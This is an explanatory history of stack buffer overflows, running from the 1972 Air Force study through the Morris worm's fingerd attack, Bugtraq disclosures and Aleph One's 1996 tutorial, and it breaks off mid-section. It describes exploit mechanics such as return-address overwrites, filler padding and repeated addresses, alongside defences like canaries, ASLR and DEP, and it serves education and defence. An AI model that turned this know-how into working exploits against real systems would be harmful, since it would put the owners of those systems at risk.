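# Buffer overflows and the shift from patching single bugs to generic mitigations

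## What is a stack buffer overflow, and how does it give an attacker control?

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and changes whatever lies next to it. Often the program just crashes. But if the neighbouring memory controls what the program does next, an attacker who chooses the input can also choose the program's behaviour, and may be able to run their own instructions on someone else's computer. The flaw occurs mainly in C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers.

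The *Secure by Design Alert* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI describes buffer overflows as a prevalent defect that regularly leads to system compromise. It classes them as "unforgivable" because developers have had effective remedies for some twenty years. For a long time, defenders fixed overflows one program at a time. From the late 1990s, they also built defences that make the whole class harder to exploit, wherever the individual bugs are.

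### Memory, buffers and the stack

A computer's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. Programmers write addresses in hexadecimal (base 16) with the prefix 0x. On a 32-bit machine, an address takes up four bytes. In *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, Aleph One (1996) defines a buffer as a contiguous block of memory that holds several items of the same type. The items are usually characters, such as those in a user name or a line of text.

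Instructions are stored in memory too. The processor keeps the address of the next one in a small internal store, the instruction pointer, and mostly runs instructions in order. This order is interrupted when the program calls a function, a piece of code that other parts of the program can use. When the function finishes, execution has to resume just after the call. Many places may call the same function, so the program has to record where to resume each time, in what is called the return address.

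Return addresses live on the stack, the memory in which a running program keeps each active function's local variables and the place to return to. Every call adds a block to the stack, the function's stack frame, and every return removes the newest block. On a 32-bit Intel processor a simple frame contains, from higher addresses to lower ones:

- the return address (4 bytes);
- the saved frame pointer (4 bytes), which the calling function will need again to find its own variables;
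- the function's local variables, including any buffers.

The stack on these machines grows towards lower addresses, but a program fills a buffer from its lowest address upward. So in the simplest case, the bytes just past the end of a buffer are the saved frame pointer and then the return address.

### Why C lets the write happen

A C string does not store its length, and a zero byte marks its end. The standard library function `strcpy` takes two addresses and copies bytes from one to the other until it has copied a zero byte, but it is not given the size of the destination. The function `gets` does much the same with a line of input, and it proved so dangerous that the 2011 revision of the C standard dropped it, according to *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a set of 2026 course notes from Portland State University. Besides the language itself, Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998),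 in *StackGuard*, blamed a culture among C programmers that favours speed and leaves out error checks where it can.

Code can overflow a buffer without calling notoriously unsafe functions such as strcpy. *Low-Level Software Security by Example* (Erlingsson, Younan and Piessens, 2010) shows a short function that joins two strings using strcpy and a related library call, then a version that uses plain loops and no library calls. Both versions have the same vulnerability. The code that the Blaster worm exploited in 2003 used similar loops, which is one reason neither analysis tools nor human reviewers had caught the flaw.

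The obvious fix is to check every write against the size of its buffer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out or check for out-of-bounds access, and CISA recommends them for new software. Existing code is harder to protect this way. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) called it unrealistic to rewrite the billions of lines of C and C++ in use. They also reviewed tools that add the checks to old programs automatically. One of these, SoftBound, records the bounds of every pointer (a stored address) and checks them at each use. It catches every overrun if it covers every part of the program, but it slows programs by 67% on average. In their comparison, techniques that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% tended not to come into wide use.

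### Sixteen, twenty and twenty-four bytes

For example, a function on a 32-bit Intel machine might have a single 16-byte buffer and copy a string into it without checking the string's length. The addresses below come from an example by Erlingsson and colleagues. The byte counts include the zero that ends the string.

| Address | What the program keeps there | 16 bytes written | 20 bytes written | 24 bytes written |
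|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0012ff54 | return address (4 bytes) | intact | intact | overwritten |
| 0x0012ff50 | saved frame pointer (4 bytes) | intact | overwritten | overwritten |
| 0x0012ff40 | buffer (16 bytes) | full | full | full |

Writing sixteen bytes fills the buffer without overwriting anything else. A string of fifteen characters takes up all sixteen bytes because it ends with a terminating zero, so a sixteen-character string writes one byte past the end of the buffer.

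Writing twenty bytes replaces the saved frame pointer with the last four. The function still returns to the right place, but the calling function then looks for its variables at a wrong address and will probably malfunction. In a variant of the attack that Erlingsson and colleagues mention, the attacker corrupts only the saved frame pointer and gains control when the calling function returns.

In the worked example, the program joins "file://" to "asdfasdfasdfasdf", which makes 23 characters and a zero. These 24 bytes are enough to reach the return address. The last four, the letters s, d and f and the zero, overwrite the original address, 0x00401263, which pointed to the program's own code. The return address is now 0x00666473, the character codes of those three letters and the zero (Intel processors store the bytes of a number in reverse order). The function keeps running until it ends,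 when the processor loads those four bytes into the instruction pointer and continues from there. The processor cannot detect that a string, rather than a function call, put them there.

If the bytes are accidental, the program usually crashes. Aleph One demonstrates this by writing a long run of the letter A, whose code is 0x41, into a 16-byte buffer. The return address becomes 0x41414141, which is outside the memory the program may use, so the operating system stops the program. An attacker instead chooses bytes that form a useful address. In the layout above, the last three characters and the closing zero form 0x0012ff48, an address inside the buffer, in the middle of the data the attacker just supplied.

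### From a wrong address to control

Cowan and colleagues describe the classic attack as having two goals that depend on each other. The attacker must get code into the program's memory and change the return address to point to that code. One oversized string can do both, because the buffer it overflows is also a convenient place to put the code. Attackers call this code shellcode because it usually opens a shell, a prompt where the attacker can type further commands.

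The injected code runs with the rights of the program it enters. An overflow in a program that a user has started under their own account therefore gives that user few new rights, so attackers had more to gain from privileged programs. On Unix systems, the administrator account, root, can do anything. Many background services ran as root, and so did some ordinary utilities, whoever started them. An overflow in one of these gave anyone with an account on the machine administrator rights. If the program also took input from the network, anyone who could send the machine a message could try the attack, even without an account. Cowan and colleagues remark that new attacks of this class were no longer intellectually interesting, but were no less critical for the security of real systems.

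### The four conditions

A classic stack exploit works only if four things are true together:

1. An unchecked write reaches the return address.
2. Nothing detects the change before the function returns.
3. The attacker knows an address to jump to.
4. The memory at that address runs as code.

The list condenses Szekeres and colleagues' six-step model of an attack, from the first bad pointer to when the attacker's code starts running.

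The unchecked write is the programming error. The other three conditions depend on the machine, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and the operating system, which for a long time met all three by default. Compilers did not add a check between the overwrite and the return, where it could have caught the damage. The stack began at a fixed address, so an attacker could study a copy of the program and work out where the buffer would be on the victim's machine. A wrong guess generally just crashed the program. Conventional computers also keep code and data in the same memory, and nothing marked which bytes were instructions and which were user input, so the machine could run data as code. Erlingsson and colleagues note that most programs never treat data as code, apart from special cases such as the just-in-time compilers in browsers, which produce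 machine code as they run.

Each of the main defences removes one condition the attack needs. Bounds checks prevent the unchecked write. Stack canaries are values next to the return address, and checking them before a function returns lets the program detect the overwrite. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable places, so the attacker no longer knows the address. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) marks data memory as non-executable, so the injected bytes cannot run.

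The classic attack needs all four conditions, so removing any one of them stops it. But an attacker who finds another way to meet the missing condition, for instance by learning the address through a second flaw, can carry on. Erlingsson and colleagues rate canaries, DEP and ASLR all as partial defences that are stronger together than alone. In *SoK*, a 2026 paper that reworks the earlier six-step model, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert draw exploitation as a graph in which each step gives the attacker a new capability. They mark the steps that a defence blocks and look for a route that is still open. They call a defence fragile if it tends to fail when its assumptions stop holding, and they find many published defences fragile.

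The conditions describe stack overflows. Two related flaws work differently. A heap overflow also writes past the end of a buffer, but the buffer is in the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, so the overflow corrupts neighbouring objects and the pointers inside them instead of a return address. In a use-after-free bug, the program keeps using a pointer to memory it has already freed, without overrunning any buffer. If an attacker's data now occupy that memory, the program treats them as the old object.

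### Patches and generic mitigations

The toy function can illustrate four more terms that recur in this history. Its missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. A string built to exceed the buffer and redirect the return address is an exploit. A new version of the program that adds the length check is a patch, which removes this vulnerability but doesn't protect any other program. A generic mitigation makes a whole class of vulnerabilities harder to exploit, even when defenders don't know about the individual bugs. For example, a compiler that adds canaries protects the toy function along with thousands of others that nobody has examined.

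A patch is usually the more thorough remedy for a single bug, but somebody has to find the bug first, and repairs by hand can go wrong. Erlingsson and colleagues describe a programmer who removes an overflow by replacing strcpy with a newer function that refuses input too long for the buffer, but creates a different vulnerability by forgetting to clear the buffer beforehand. When an oversized string arrives, the function copies nothing, and the program compares whatever text an earlier call left in the buffer as if it were the new input.

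When an automatic mitigation detects an attack, it shuts the program down, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug can decide how the program should handle an oversized input so that it can recover and carry on. *Eternal War in Memory* (2014) presents this as a trade-off between the two approaches. The shutdown is deliberate because, as Cowan and colleagues explain, an unknown amount of the program's memory is already corrupt by the time a canary reveals an overflow, and the program cannot safely continue. An attacker who only wants to knock a service offline may therefore still succeed, but a crash harms the defender much less than an attacker gaining administrator rights.

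Jacobs and colleagues distinguish defences that target the vulnerability, such as automatic bounds checks, from those that target the exploit, such as canaries and DEP. The latter leave the bug in place and interfere with attempts to exploit it. Cowan and colleagues made a similar distinction in 1998. They wrote that patches tackle an overflow at its source, the vulnerable program, and proposed tackling it at its destination, the stack.

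## Why did overflows stay a matter of single patches from 1972 to 1995?

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described a flaw related to the stack overflow and set out requirements that would have blocked it. Some computers of the time already met part of those requirements, but the Unix machines that later made up much of the internet did not. After a worm used an overflow to break into some of these machines in 1988, their maintainers repaired the faulty program and looked for others like it, but did not change the machines themselves. Cowan and colleagues proposed to protect the stack against overflows 26 years after Anderson's report.

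### The Air Force study of 1972

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at once. Older machines served one user at a time, which made it easy to keep secret work separate. Time-sharing machines held several users' programs in memory together, and only the operating system separated them. Anderson and the study's panel assumed that one of the users was hostile and could write programs. They concluded that almost no system then in use offered any protection against such a user.

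An appendix describes how a hostile user could attack. Under the heading "incomplete parameter checking", Anderson describes an operating system with a function that moved limited amounts of data between the system's memory and the user's. The code did not properly check the source and destination addresses, so a user could overwrite parts of the monitor. Anderson adds that a user could inject code into the monitor this way and "seize control of the machine".

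Histories of the buffer overflow often begin with this passage, which describes an unchecked copy into the operating system. The attacker supplied a bad destination address and wrote directly over the monitor. This differs from the attack on a return address, which overruns a buffer on the stack and takes effect when a function returns. In both attacks, a program copies an outsider's bytes without checking where they will land.

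Anderson thought this kind of flaw harder to counter than the first two in the appendix, which involve data left behind in shared or reused storage. The functions involved did their own jobs correctly but interacted in ways their programmers had not foreseen. Operating systems were too large for a few knowledgeable people to design and check, and with so many programmers, somebody would almost certainly leave out an important check.

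The study also describes an attack on a Honeywell time-sharing system. Its operators knew that unrestricted programming was dangerous, so they limited ordinary users to BASIC and a version of FORTRAN without file access or subroutines. The FORTRAN system checked array references in the main program, and the attack did not break those checks. Instead, it used a kind of jump statement that took its destination from an integer variable, which the compiler did not distinguish from any other integer. The attackers filled an array with numbers that were also machine instructions and jumped to it. Their code then read users' names and passwords from a work area that the operating system had failed to clear. The attack wrote nothing out of bounds, but it depended on one of the four conditions of a stack exploit, which is that memory holding data can also run as code.

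For systems in which users may program only in an approved language, the study gives four requirements:

- Code stays rigorously separate from data of all kinds, including constants.
- The system validates every reference to data, so that none of them reaches a code location.
- It validates every transfer of control, so that execution continues only inside the code area and at a recognised label.
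- It validates every input and output transfer, so that the data are ones the user may read or write and do not overflow the array.

The fourth requirement rules out the oversized input, and the others would keep injected bytes from running even if the input got through. None of them depends on knowing about a particular bug. Anderson suggested enforcing them with an interpreter, a program that checks and carries out each step of the user's program, but conceded that this might be too slow for some uses.

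The panel strongly emphasised its belief that "patching" known faults was "futile" for achieving multilevel security, at least without a better technical foundation than anyone then had. This claim was limited to multilevel security, which means keeping users with different clearances apart on one machine. A hostile programmer needs only one remaining hole to defeat that separation.

The panel instead recommended studying whether the Air Force could rewrite selected parts of an operating system to follow an abstract model of what the system should enforce. This was its most controversial recommendation, and the panel itself had little hope for it. The work was projected to cost about $3.5 million over five years for one system, and each further system would take 80 to 90% as much effort. The panel also saw no prospect of replacing the computers the Air Force already owned. So even the people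 who called patching futile had no affordable way to secure existing machines.

### Machines with protection built in

Better-protected machines did exist. The Burroughs B5000, from the early 1960s, used a flag bit to tell ordinary data from control words. Some control words were descriptors, which recorded an array's start and length, and the hardware checked array references against that length. Burroughs also wrote the machine's operating system in ALGOL, a high-level language, when most operating systems were still written in machine-level code. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the designers of Multics, a time-sharing system conceived at MIT in 1965, knew about this work.

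Karger and Schell evaluated the security of Multics for the Air Force in the early 1970s. When they reviewed its published security problems three decades later, they found essentially no buffer overflows. They partly credit PL/I, the language in which most of the system was written. Every PL/I string has a maximum length, and when the compiled code copies a string, it cuts off whatever does not fit, even if the programmer has not switched on full length checking. They write that a PL/I programmer would have to work very hard to produce an overflow, while a C programmer has to work very hard to avoid one.

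The hardware helped in three ways. Most importantly, Multics used permission bits that stopped the processor from executing data, which is the idea behind DEP. Multics also divided memory into segments, and a reference past the end of one caused a fault instead of reaching the next. Finally, its stack grew towards higher addresses, so an overflow ran into unused space rather than the function's own return address.

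The third of these, the upward-growing stack, was the weakest protection. If a function hands its buffer to a copying routine, the routine's own frame lies above the buffer on such a stack, so an overflow can reach the routine's return address. Karger and Schell say only that the upward stack made exploitation much more difficult, and that the features together made overflows much less likely. The clean record also comes from a system with far fewer installations than Unix, so fewer people were looking for holes in it. Multics had plenty of other flaws. During their evaluation, Karger and Schell planted a trap door, a hidden way in, at the development site, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Still, Multics showed that a working commercial system could remove several of the conditions for a stack exploit at once.

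### Why C and Unix spread without it

Unix took many of its concepts from Multics, but its programmers wrote it in C, for much smaller machines. Universities could get it cheaply with its source code, and people could move it to new hardware without rewriting most of it. BSD, the version from the University of California at Berkeley, brought networking software to many research sites. Neither the language nor the usual hardware gave these sites the protection that Multics had.

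C left programmers to check lengths themselves. The PDP-11, an early home of Unix, could keep instructions and data in separate address spaces, but programs did not have to use the feature. The VAX, a larger machine that many BSD sites used in the 1980s, had no execute permission bit. In the Usenet thread *Insecure hardware*, Fongheiser (1988) corrected a programmer who believed otherwise, explaining that a VAX page, the unit in which the system sets access rights, had permissions only for reading and writing.

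Karger and Schell partly blame developers for wrongly concluding, as minicomputers and personal computers spread, that security mattered less on them than on a big shared machine. This was more plausible for isolated computers than for networked ones, but the designs were already in place by the time the internet connected them. Government work on more secure designs also stopped in August 1976, when the Air Force command responsible ended its computer security work, including a project to rebuild the core of Multics. Karger and Schell say the work was inexpensive, successful and popular with its users, though they were close to the project and are hardly neutral about its end. In any case, there was no comparable effort for small machines.

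Overflows in Unix programs were already known by then. Nagle (1988), in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, recalled that a very long and suitably constructed password could break the login program in the Sixth Edition of Unix, from the mid-1970s. He was replying to another programmer, Paul Vixie, who had described overwriting a stack frame on a remote machine with executable code as "One Very Neat Trick". Nagle agreed, but thought it was not all that uncommon, given C's loose handling of array sizes.

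### The worm of 2 November 1988

The remote machines in Vixie's remark were victims of the Morris worm. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without needing a host program. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1988) uses Cornell mail logs to date its test or launch to 5:01:59 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988 and the infection of a second Cornell machine to 5:04. Others at the time believed the worm had started from a machine at MIT.

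The worm had several ways of spreading, and only one was a buffer overflow. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, reconstructed them from decompiled copies, that is, from the worm's machine code translated back into a readable program. The worm guessed passwords, and it used lists of trusted machines that let their users log in without one. It exploited a debugging option in the mail program sendmail that let a sender run commands on the receiving machine. The overflow was in fingerd, a background program that answered requests over the network for information about a machine's users. Spafford's account and a message by Torek (1988), in the same Usenet thread, which examined the layout of the input, give the steps:

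1. The worm connected to fingerd on the target machine, as any remote user could.
2. fingerd called the C function gets to read one line into a buffer of 512 bytes. The buffer was a local variable of the program's main function, so it lay on the stack.
3. The worm sent 536 bytes. The input contained 400 bytes of filler, each of which is a VAX instruction that does nothing. After them came a short piece of machine code, many zeros, and finally an imitation stack frame.
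4. gets copied everything. The excess overwrote the real stack frame, and the return address now pointed back into the buffer.
5. When the main function returned, the processor ran through filler to the machine code, which started a shell.
6. The shell was still attached to the worm's network connection. The worm used it to send over a 99-line C program, compile it and run it, and that program fetched the rest of the worm.

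All four conditions for a classic exploit held. Only the address took some work, because the buffer's exact position depended on things like the settings a machine passed to its programs at startup. The filler gave the worm a margin of up to 400 bytes, because a jump to any part of it would still lead to the code. Torek thought a number of local changes could have moved the stack far enough to foil the attack.

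*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) confirms that the overflow worked only on VAX machines running 4.3 BSD. The worm also infected Sun 3 workstations, but by other routes. When it sent the same 536 bytes to fingerd on a Sun, fingerd crashed because the instructions and stack layout were wrong for that machine. To find out how hard a Sun version would have been, Spafford asked three graduate students at Purdue University to write one. They needed less than three hours, so the difference between the machines had protected the Suns only because nobody had yet written such a version.

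### How many machines did it infect?

The usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the worm began as a guess. On the evening of 3 November, a Boston television crew interviewed James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who were responsible for computing and networks at MIT. They said that the internet had 60,000 host computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who were part of the MIT response, call the infection rate "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters then applied MIT's 10% to all 60,000 hosts. Some explained the calculation, but many reported only that the worm had infected at least 6,000 machines.

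Spafford gives a more cautious figure of thousands of machines. Neither figure separates the overflow from the worm's other methods, so neither measures how well the fingerd attack worked.

The worm did its damage by infecting the same machines repeatedly, which overloaded them. It contained no code to destroy data. Copies of the worm were supposed to check for each other and shut down duplicates, but one in seven skipped the check and kept running. Some machines became so busy that they could do no other work, which is also why administrators noticed the worm so quickly.

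### Finding and fixing the hole

At first, most of the people fighting the worm did not know about the overflow. Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first repair, for sendmail, just before 6 a.m. on 3 November. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. That advice worked against any route of entry, including undiscovered ones, but it was an emergency measure that inconvenienced everyone who wanted to compile a program.

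Andy Sudduth at Harvard had sent an anonymous warning more than two hours earlier. It told administrators either to stop running fingerd or to fix it so that it would not overwrite the stack when reading from the network. Mail delays kept the message from reaching MIT until Saturday. Ed Wang at Berkeley worked out the fingerd attack around 8 a.m. on Thursday and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over.

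On Thursday evening, MIT got a clue to how the worm was spreading. It had turned up on a machine whose mail program had the debugging option off, running under a user name that only the finger service used. A serious hole in fingerd seemed unlikely because the program was so short. But Bill Sommerfeld guessed that the input was overwriting the saved return address, saw in the source code that the buffer was on the stack, and wrote a harmless test program that exploited the hole to send back the word "Bozo!".

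At 10:18 p.m., Bostic posted a new fingerd with two changes that protected only that program. It replaced gets with fgets, which takes the size of the buffer and reads no more than fits. It also ended the main function by exiting the program instead of returning, so the program never used main's return address, which the attack relied on overwriting.

The worm's other main hole shows how such repairs could fail to reach users. *Sendmail Debug Mode*, a chapter of the MIT analysis, reports that several people had warned Berkeley during the previous major release of BSD about sendmail's debug option, which was on by default. The next release still had it on, and so did Sun's. Some sites, including MIT's Project Athena, had turned it off themselves, but many others had no source code and probably could not.

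There is also weaker evidence of an earlier warning about fingerd. Spafford heard from someone at a meeting that Professor Rick Rashid of Carnegie Mellon University said Morris had revealed the bug to staff there well over a year before the worm. Spafford presents this third-hand account as unconfirmed.

### Advice, audits and an emergency centre

Spafford saw that the problem extended beyond fingerd, because other common C functions, such as strcpy and sprintf, could overrun a buffer in the same way. Experienced programmers knew this but kept using them. Spafford recommended that developers write replacements that take a size limit, then check every network server and privileged program for unchecked calls. Berkeley had already searched its servers for gets and found it in only two, fingerd and timed, which keeps clocks synchronised.

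An audit is patching on a larger scale. It can remove a bug before anyone exploits it, which is better than waiting for the next worm, but somebody still has to find and correct each call. Other programmers doubted how often that would happen. In *Implications of recent virus (Trojan Horse) attack*, Bloom (1988) reported rarely seeing anyone give the input function scanf a size limit, even though it was easy to do.

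Some wanted to abolish the worst function, gets. In *retiring gets(3)*, Collyer (1988) appealed to programmers to delete it from their C libraries and to press vendors and standards committees to do the same. The function was left over from an old library that a newer one had replaced by 1979, and the research group at Bell Labs had already deleted it. A week after the worm, Lawitzke (1988) replied in the same discussion to ask what was wrong with using gets. The danger was evidently not common knowledge even among readers of a C discussion group.

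The committee drafting the C standard kept gets. Gwyn (1988) defended that decision in the discussion of the attack, despite having probably voted to remove the function. Gwyn argued that gets had safe uses, that a lot of existing code called it, and that several other standard functions had similar problems. The worm had also got in through a hole unrelated to gets. Gwyn thought the general problem was a lack of attention to detail in security-related code, which banning a sometimes useful tool would not fix. Gwyn was right that banning one function would leave most overflows possible, but calling for more care still left each programmer to prevent them. The standard included gets until 2011.

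Spafford (1989) reports in *The Internet Worm* that by June 1989 auditors had found at least two more long-standing flaws of the same kind in standard BSD commands, and that many patches were circulating. He expected programmers to keep using the risky functions and to introduce new flaws with them "as our memory of this incident fades".

The institutional response was mainly about communication. Government agencies and researchers met in Baltimore on 8 November. The agenda, preserved in *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, included a discussion of a government network for information on malicious code. Participants recommended a formal crisis centre, but nobody set one up immediately. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, noted that no vendors took part and doubted whether the recommendations would be effective.

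On 29 November, an intruder used a flaw in an old version of a file-transfer program to break into a machine on the military network MILNET. The break-in, so soon after the worm, prompted the US defence research agency DARPA to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon. CERT was to act as a switchboard and coordinator for security emergencies. Spafford thought it was perhaps a step in the right direction, but noted that it did not cover parts of the internet and had recruited few volunteers from industry and universities, where the solution to the worm had come from.

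The worm had shown the need for such a centre. Many administrators had learned about the worm from newspapers or television, and some sites were still disconnected three weeks later. Better communication could get a patch to more machines sooner, but it could not help sites that had no staff or budget to install patches. Spafford objected to blaming such sites for the worm. Even with better communication, the next overflow would still need its own patch.

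### Keeping the worm's code private

The people who had decompiled the worm also had to decide how much to publish. Those at the Baltimore meeting agreed not to give their reconstructed code to the general public, because others might use it as the framework for a new worm. Spafford's report describes the worm function by function but omits almost all of its source code. The MIT group made the same choice because, although they wanted people to understand the methods, they thought it would be far too easy to take working code, add a destructive line or two and recompile it.

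Spafford nevertheless described secrecy as only a delaying tactic, and wrote that keeping security details secret had historically proved ineffective in the long term. By 8 December at least eleven decompiled versions of the worm existed, and hundreds of sites had copies of the original. Vendors and administrators had good reasons to study it. People later disputed whether secrecy also delayed better defences. Spafford's own report explained the overflow in enough detail for a skilled reader to understand it and included a replacement for fingerd.

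### An argument about hardware

In late November, programmers on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, began to ask whether the hardware was at fault. Lawrence Cipriani wondered whether the worm had succeeded because its target processors could run code from data memory. Rahul Dhesi doubted that separating code from data would have helped. The stack holds return addresses as well as data, so an overlong line would still have overwritten the return addresses.

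Gwyn replied in the hardware thread that this was wrong. With code and data kept separate, the overflow could still change the return address, but the processor would look for the next instruction in code memory, where an ordinary program cannot normally write. The worm's own instructions would have been in data memory, so the processor would not have run them. Gwyn added that the separation had to be compulsory to be a security barrier, that tagged hardware might also be one, and that plenty of other holes would remain.

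Torek agreed that refusing to execute writable pages would have stopped this particular attack, though perhaps not a similar one, since the attacker could still have replaced the stack frame and changed other data on the stack. Torek also suggested an obstacle that amounts to a small version of ASLR. The code that starts each C program could move the stack by a pseudo-random amount, which "would certainly be easy enough".

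A few days later in the same thread, Gathman (1988) described how an attacker might use code reuse against programs that already kept code and data apart, as programs on the PDP-11 could. By arranging suitable addresses on the stack, an intruder could run selected pieces of the program's existing code in any order, without injecting any instructions. The libraries included with a typical program would supply plenty of usable code, including a function that starts other programs.

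Others in the discussion objected that legitimate software needed executable data. Spencer (1988) pointed out that interpreters can gain a lot of speed by generating machine code as they run. A program could ask the operating system to turn each finished piece from data into code, but those requests might be too slow. Chase (1988) mentioned that some code for handling signals, which interrupt a running program, reportedly wrote instructions onto the stack and executed them. Some Lisp systems and some techniques for nested functions did something similar. Chase wanted an operating system call that would let a program change the permissions of individual pages of memory.

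Within about a week, a handful of people had outlined non-executable memory, the attack that gets around it, a randomised stack, and the main compatibility problem, so a shortage of ideas does not explain why defenders kept to patches. But the posts contained no working implementation for the machines the worm had hit and no measurements of the changes' overhead. An administrator could install the new fingerd that evening, whereas non-executable data on the VAX would have required different hardware.

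### Where things stood by 1995

Seven years after the worm, ordinary Unix machines still had no general defence against stack overflows. Intel's processors could have used memory segments to prevent code on the stack from executing, but operating systems almost never used this feature. In 2002, Karger and Schell observed that many operating systems had only recently begun to use the execute permissions that segmentation provided.

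Vendors probably kept patching single bugs in large part because it was easier and less disruptive than a general defence. Replacing a function in one program was quick and completely fixed the known bug. Changing the compiler, the operating system or the processor would have affected every program, including the many that had no overflow and the few that needed to execute data. Vendors would have faced the extra work and disruption immediately, in return for protection against bugs that nobody had found. They were also under little pressure, because no second internet worm on the scale of Morris's had followed, and the wave of worms that struck Microsoft's products did not come until 2001 to 2003.

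Writing an exploit also took knowledge that few people had. An attacker had to understand the processor's instructions and the layout of the stack on a particular system, and most accounts of the 1988 worm deliberately omitted its code. This limited the number of attackers but did not make any machine less vulnerable.

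## What did the 1996 tutorial change?

Aleph One's tutorial was published in November 1996 in issue 49 of *Phrack*, a free online magazine for hackers. The flaw and the basic attack were old, but the tutorial added a procedure that readers could apply to one program after another. Earlier public accounts had mostly dealt with a single program on a single type of machine. Attacks were already increasing when the tutorial appeared. Aleph One opened by reporting a "large increase" over the previous few months in overflows that people were finding and exploiting, with examples from six programs and libraries.

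### Bugtraq and the web server

Much of this activity took place on Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws that started in 1993. Its members practised full disclosure, publishing the technical details of flaws, often with working exploits. But when Cowan and colleagues needed exploits to test their defence, they found security organisations such as CERT reluctant to release any. They also noted that a vulnerability often stayed out of the news until a patch was ready.

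An early overflow on the list was in the web server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Thomas Lopatic, at a university in Munich, posted the details on 13 February 1995. Huddleston (1995) forwarded them to a web security list the same evening in *NCSA httpd 1.3 exploit script has been posted*. The server accepted requests of up to 8,192 characters but copied part of each request into a 256-character buffer. Lopatic compared the bug to the one in fingerd that the 1988 worm had used.

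Lopatic had found the flaw on a Hewlett-Packard machine whose stack grew towards higher addresses. That did not protect it, because the function that copied the text overwrote its own return address. The post included the program Lopatic had used to break into the group's server, where it left a file called GOTCHA as proof. The program relied on the buffer's address and the distance from there to the return address, both of which were specific to the precompiled version of the server. For other versions, Lopatic suggested trying a range of likely values.

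CERT responded four days later with *NCSA HTTP Daemon for UNIX Vulnerability* (1995), which passed on a fix from the server's developers. NCSA (1995) told administrators that a break-in program was public, "along with step by step instructions", and offered a patch that changed one subroutine.

The day after the first post, Lopatic (1995) went further in *Fixing the NCSA HTTPD 1.3*, proposing to make the server's small and large buffers the same size and read in less text, to prevent overflows elsewhere in the program too. Lopatic admitted this was not good style. Ten days later, Lopatic warned that NCSA's patch "merely fixes one single buffer overflow" and that at least one other dangerous overflow remained. In April, Phillips (1995) reported the same problem in another function in *Still security holes in NCSA httpd 1.3R*, although NCSA had been telling users that its patch was sufficient.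 NCSA had rejected the larger buffers because they would use too much memory, and Phillips agreed.

Full disclosure led to a patch within days in this case, but the patch fixed only one bug. Even the measures Lopatic proposed would have protected only one program.

### Notes and borrowed code

In *How to write Buffer Overflows* (October 1995), mudge, a member of the hacker group L0pht, described a more general method, using a flaw in syslog, a library function that programs call to record events. The method was to send a small test program inputs of different lengths and watch in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, until the input appeared in the instruction pointer. The length at which this happened showed where the return address was. In a comment in the final program, mudge wrote that readers should now be able to do the same on other operating systems and processors.

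The notes were hard to follow, though. mudge had written them as a personal reminder and admitted forgetting the reason for one of the steps. The finished example also used an address inside mudge's own test program, so someone attacking another person's program would have had to find the right address first.

On 3 December 1995, somebody posted an exploit on Bugtraq for splitvt, a small Unix utility that divides a terminal screen in two. In *Historical Bugtraq Question*, Huger (1999) suggested that this was the first public overflow exploit for Intel's x86 processors to come with source code, and asked readers for counterexamples. In a follow-up the next day, Huger put the release of mudge's program, which was also for an Intel machine, in November. The program itself is dated October, but either date would be before the splitvt exploit.

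Huger's claim about influence is more useful than the claim about which exploit came first. According to the follow-up, dozens of exploits based on splitvt's shellcode appeared on Bugtraq fairly soon after it. Anyone who copied that code could skip writing machine instructions by hand, which was probably the hardest part for a newcomer. Huger also recalled that two older mailing lists, Core and Zardoz, had circulated overflow exploits before Bugtraq existed, including a widely used one for the file-copying program rdist. Some people had clearly been using the technique for years, but the copying Huger describes spread only after a working example was public.

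### What Aleph One taught

The article required only a basic knowledge of assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions. It began by explaining what a stack is and how a function call uses it, then added one idea with each example. Readers saw an overlong string crash a program, changed a return address so that the program skipped a single statement, and learned how to turn a short C program into shellcode. Aleph One then combined the pieces, first in a toy program and then in an attack on xterm, a real terminal program.

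The last part of the tutorial listed the C library functions that copy text without checking its length, and advised readers to look for more overflows by searching source code for these functions. Source code for free operating systems was easy to get, and Aleph One noted that many commercial systems included utilities derived from the same code. An appendix supplied shellcode for several systems. Readers could therefore search for overflows without starting from a particular bug, and reuse most of the work for each one they found.

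*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) later examined why articles of this kind mattered so much to hackers. The paper argues that an exploit works as a constructive proof that a system can carry out a computation its owners thought impossible. Other people can check the proof by running it. The paper praises Aleph One for explaining the step from input data to control of the program in two short paragraphs. It also suggests that many readers concentrated on the shellcode and missed the deeper point that the victim's own code did the copying and then made the jump. Later attackers took that idea further and stopped injecting code.

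### How exploits came to tolerate bad guesses

In an exploit written from scratch, the new address had to land exactly on the saved return address and point exactly to the start of the injected code. Cowan and colleagues explain that attackers often took the target program apart to work out both locations. The tutorial showed how to use rough estimates instead.

The first trick was to repeat the address. The attacker fills the end of the string with many copies of the same four bytes, so that one is likely to land on the return address even if the exact distance is unknown. The copies also have to line up with the four-byte slot, or it receives the end of one copy and the beginning of the next. There are only four possible alignments, so finding the right one takes at most four attempts.

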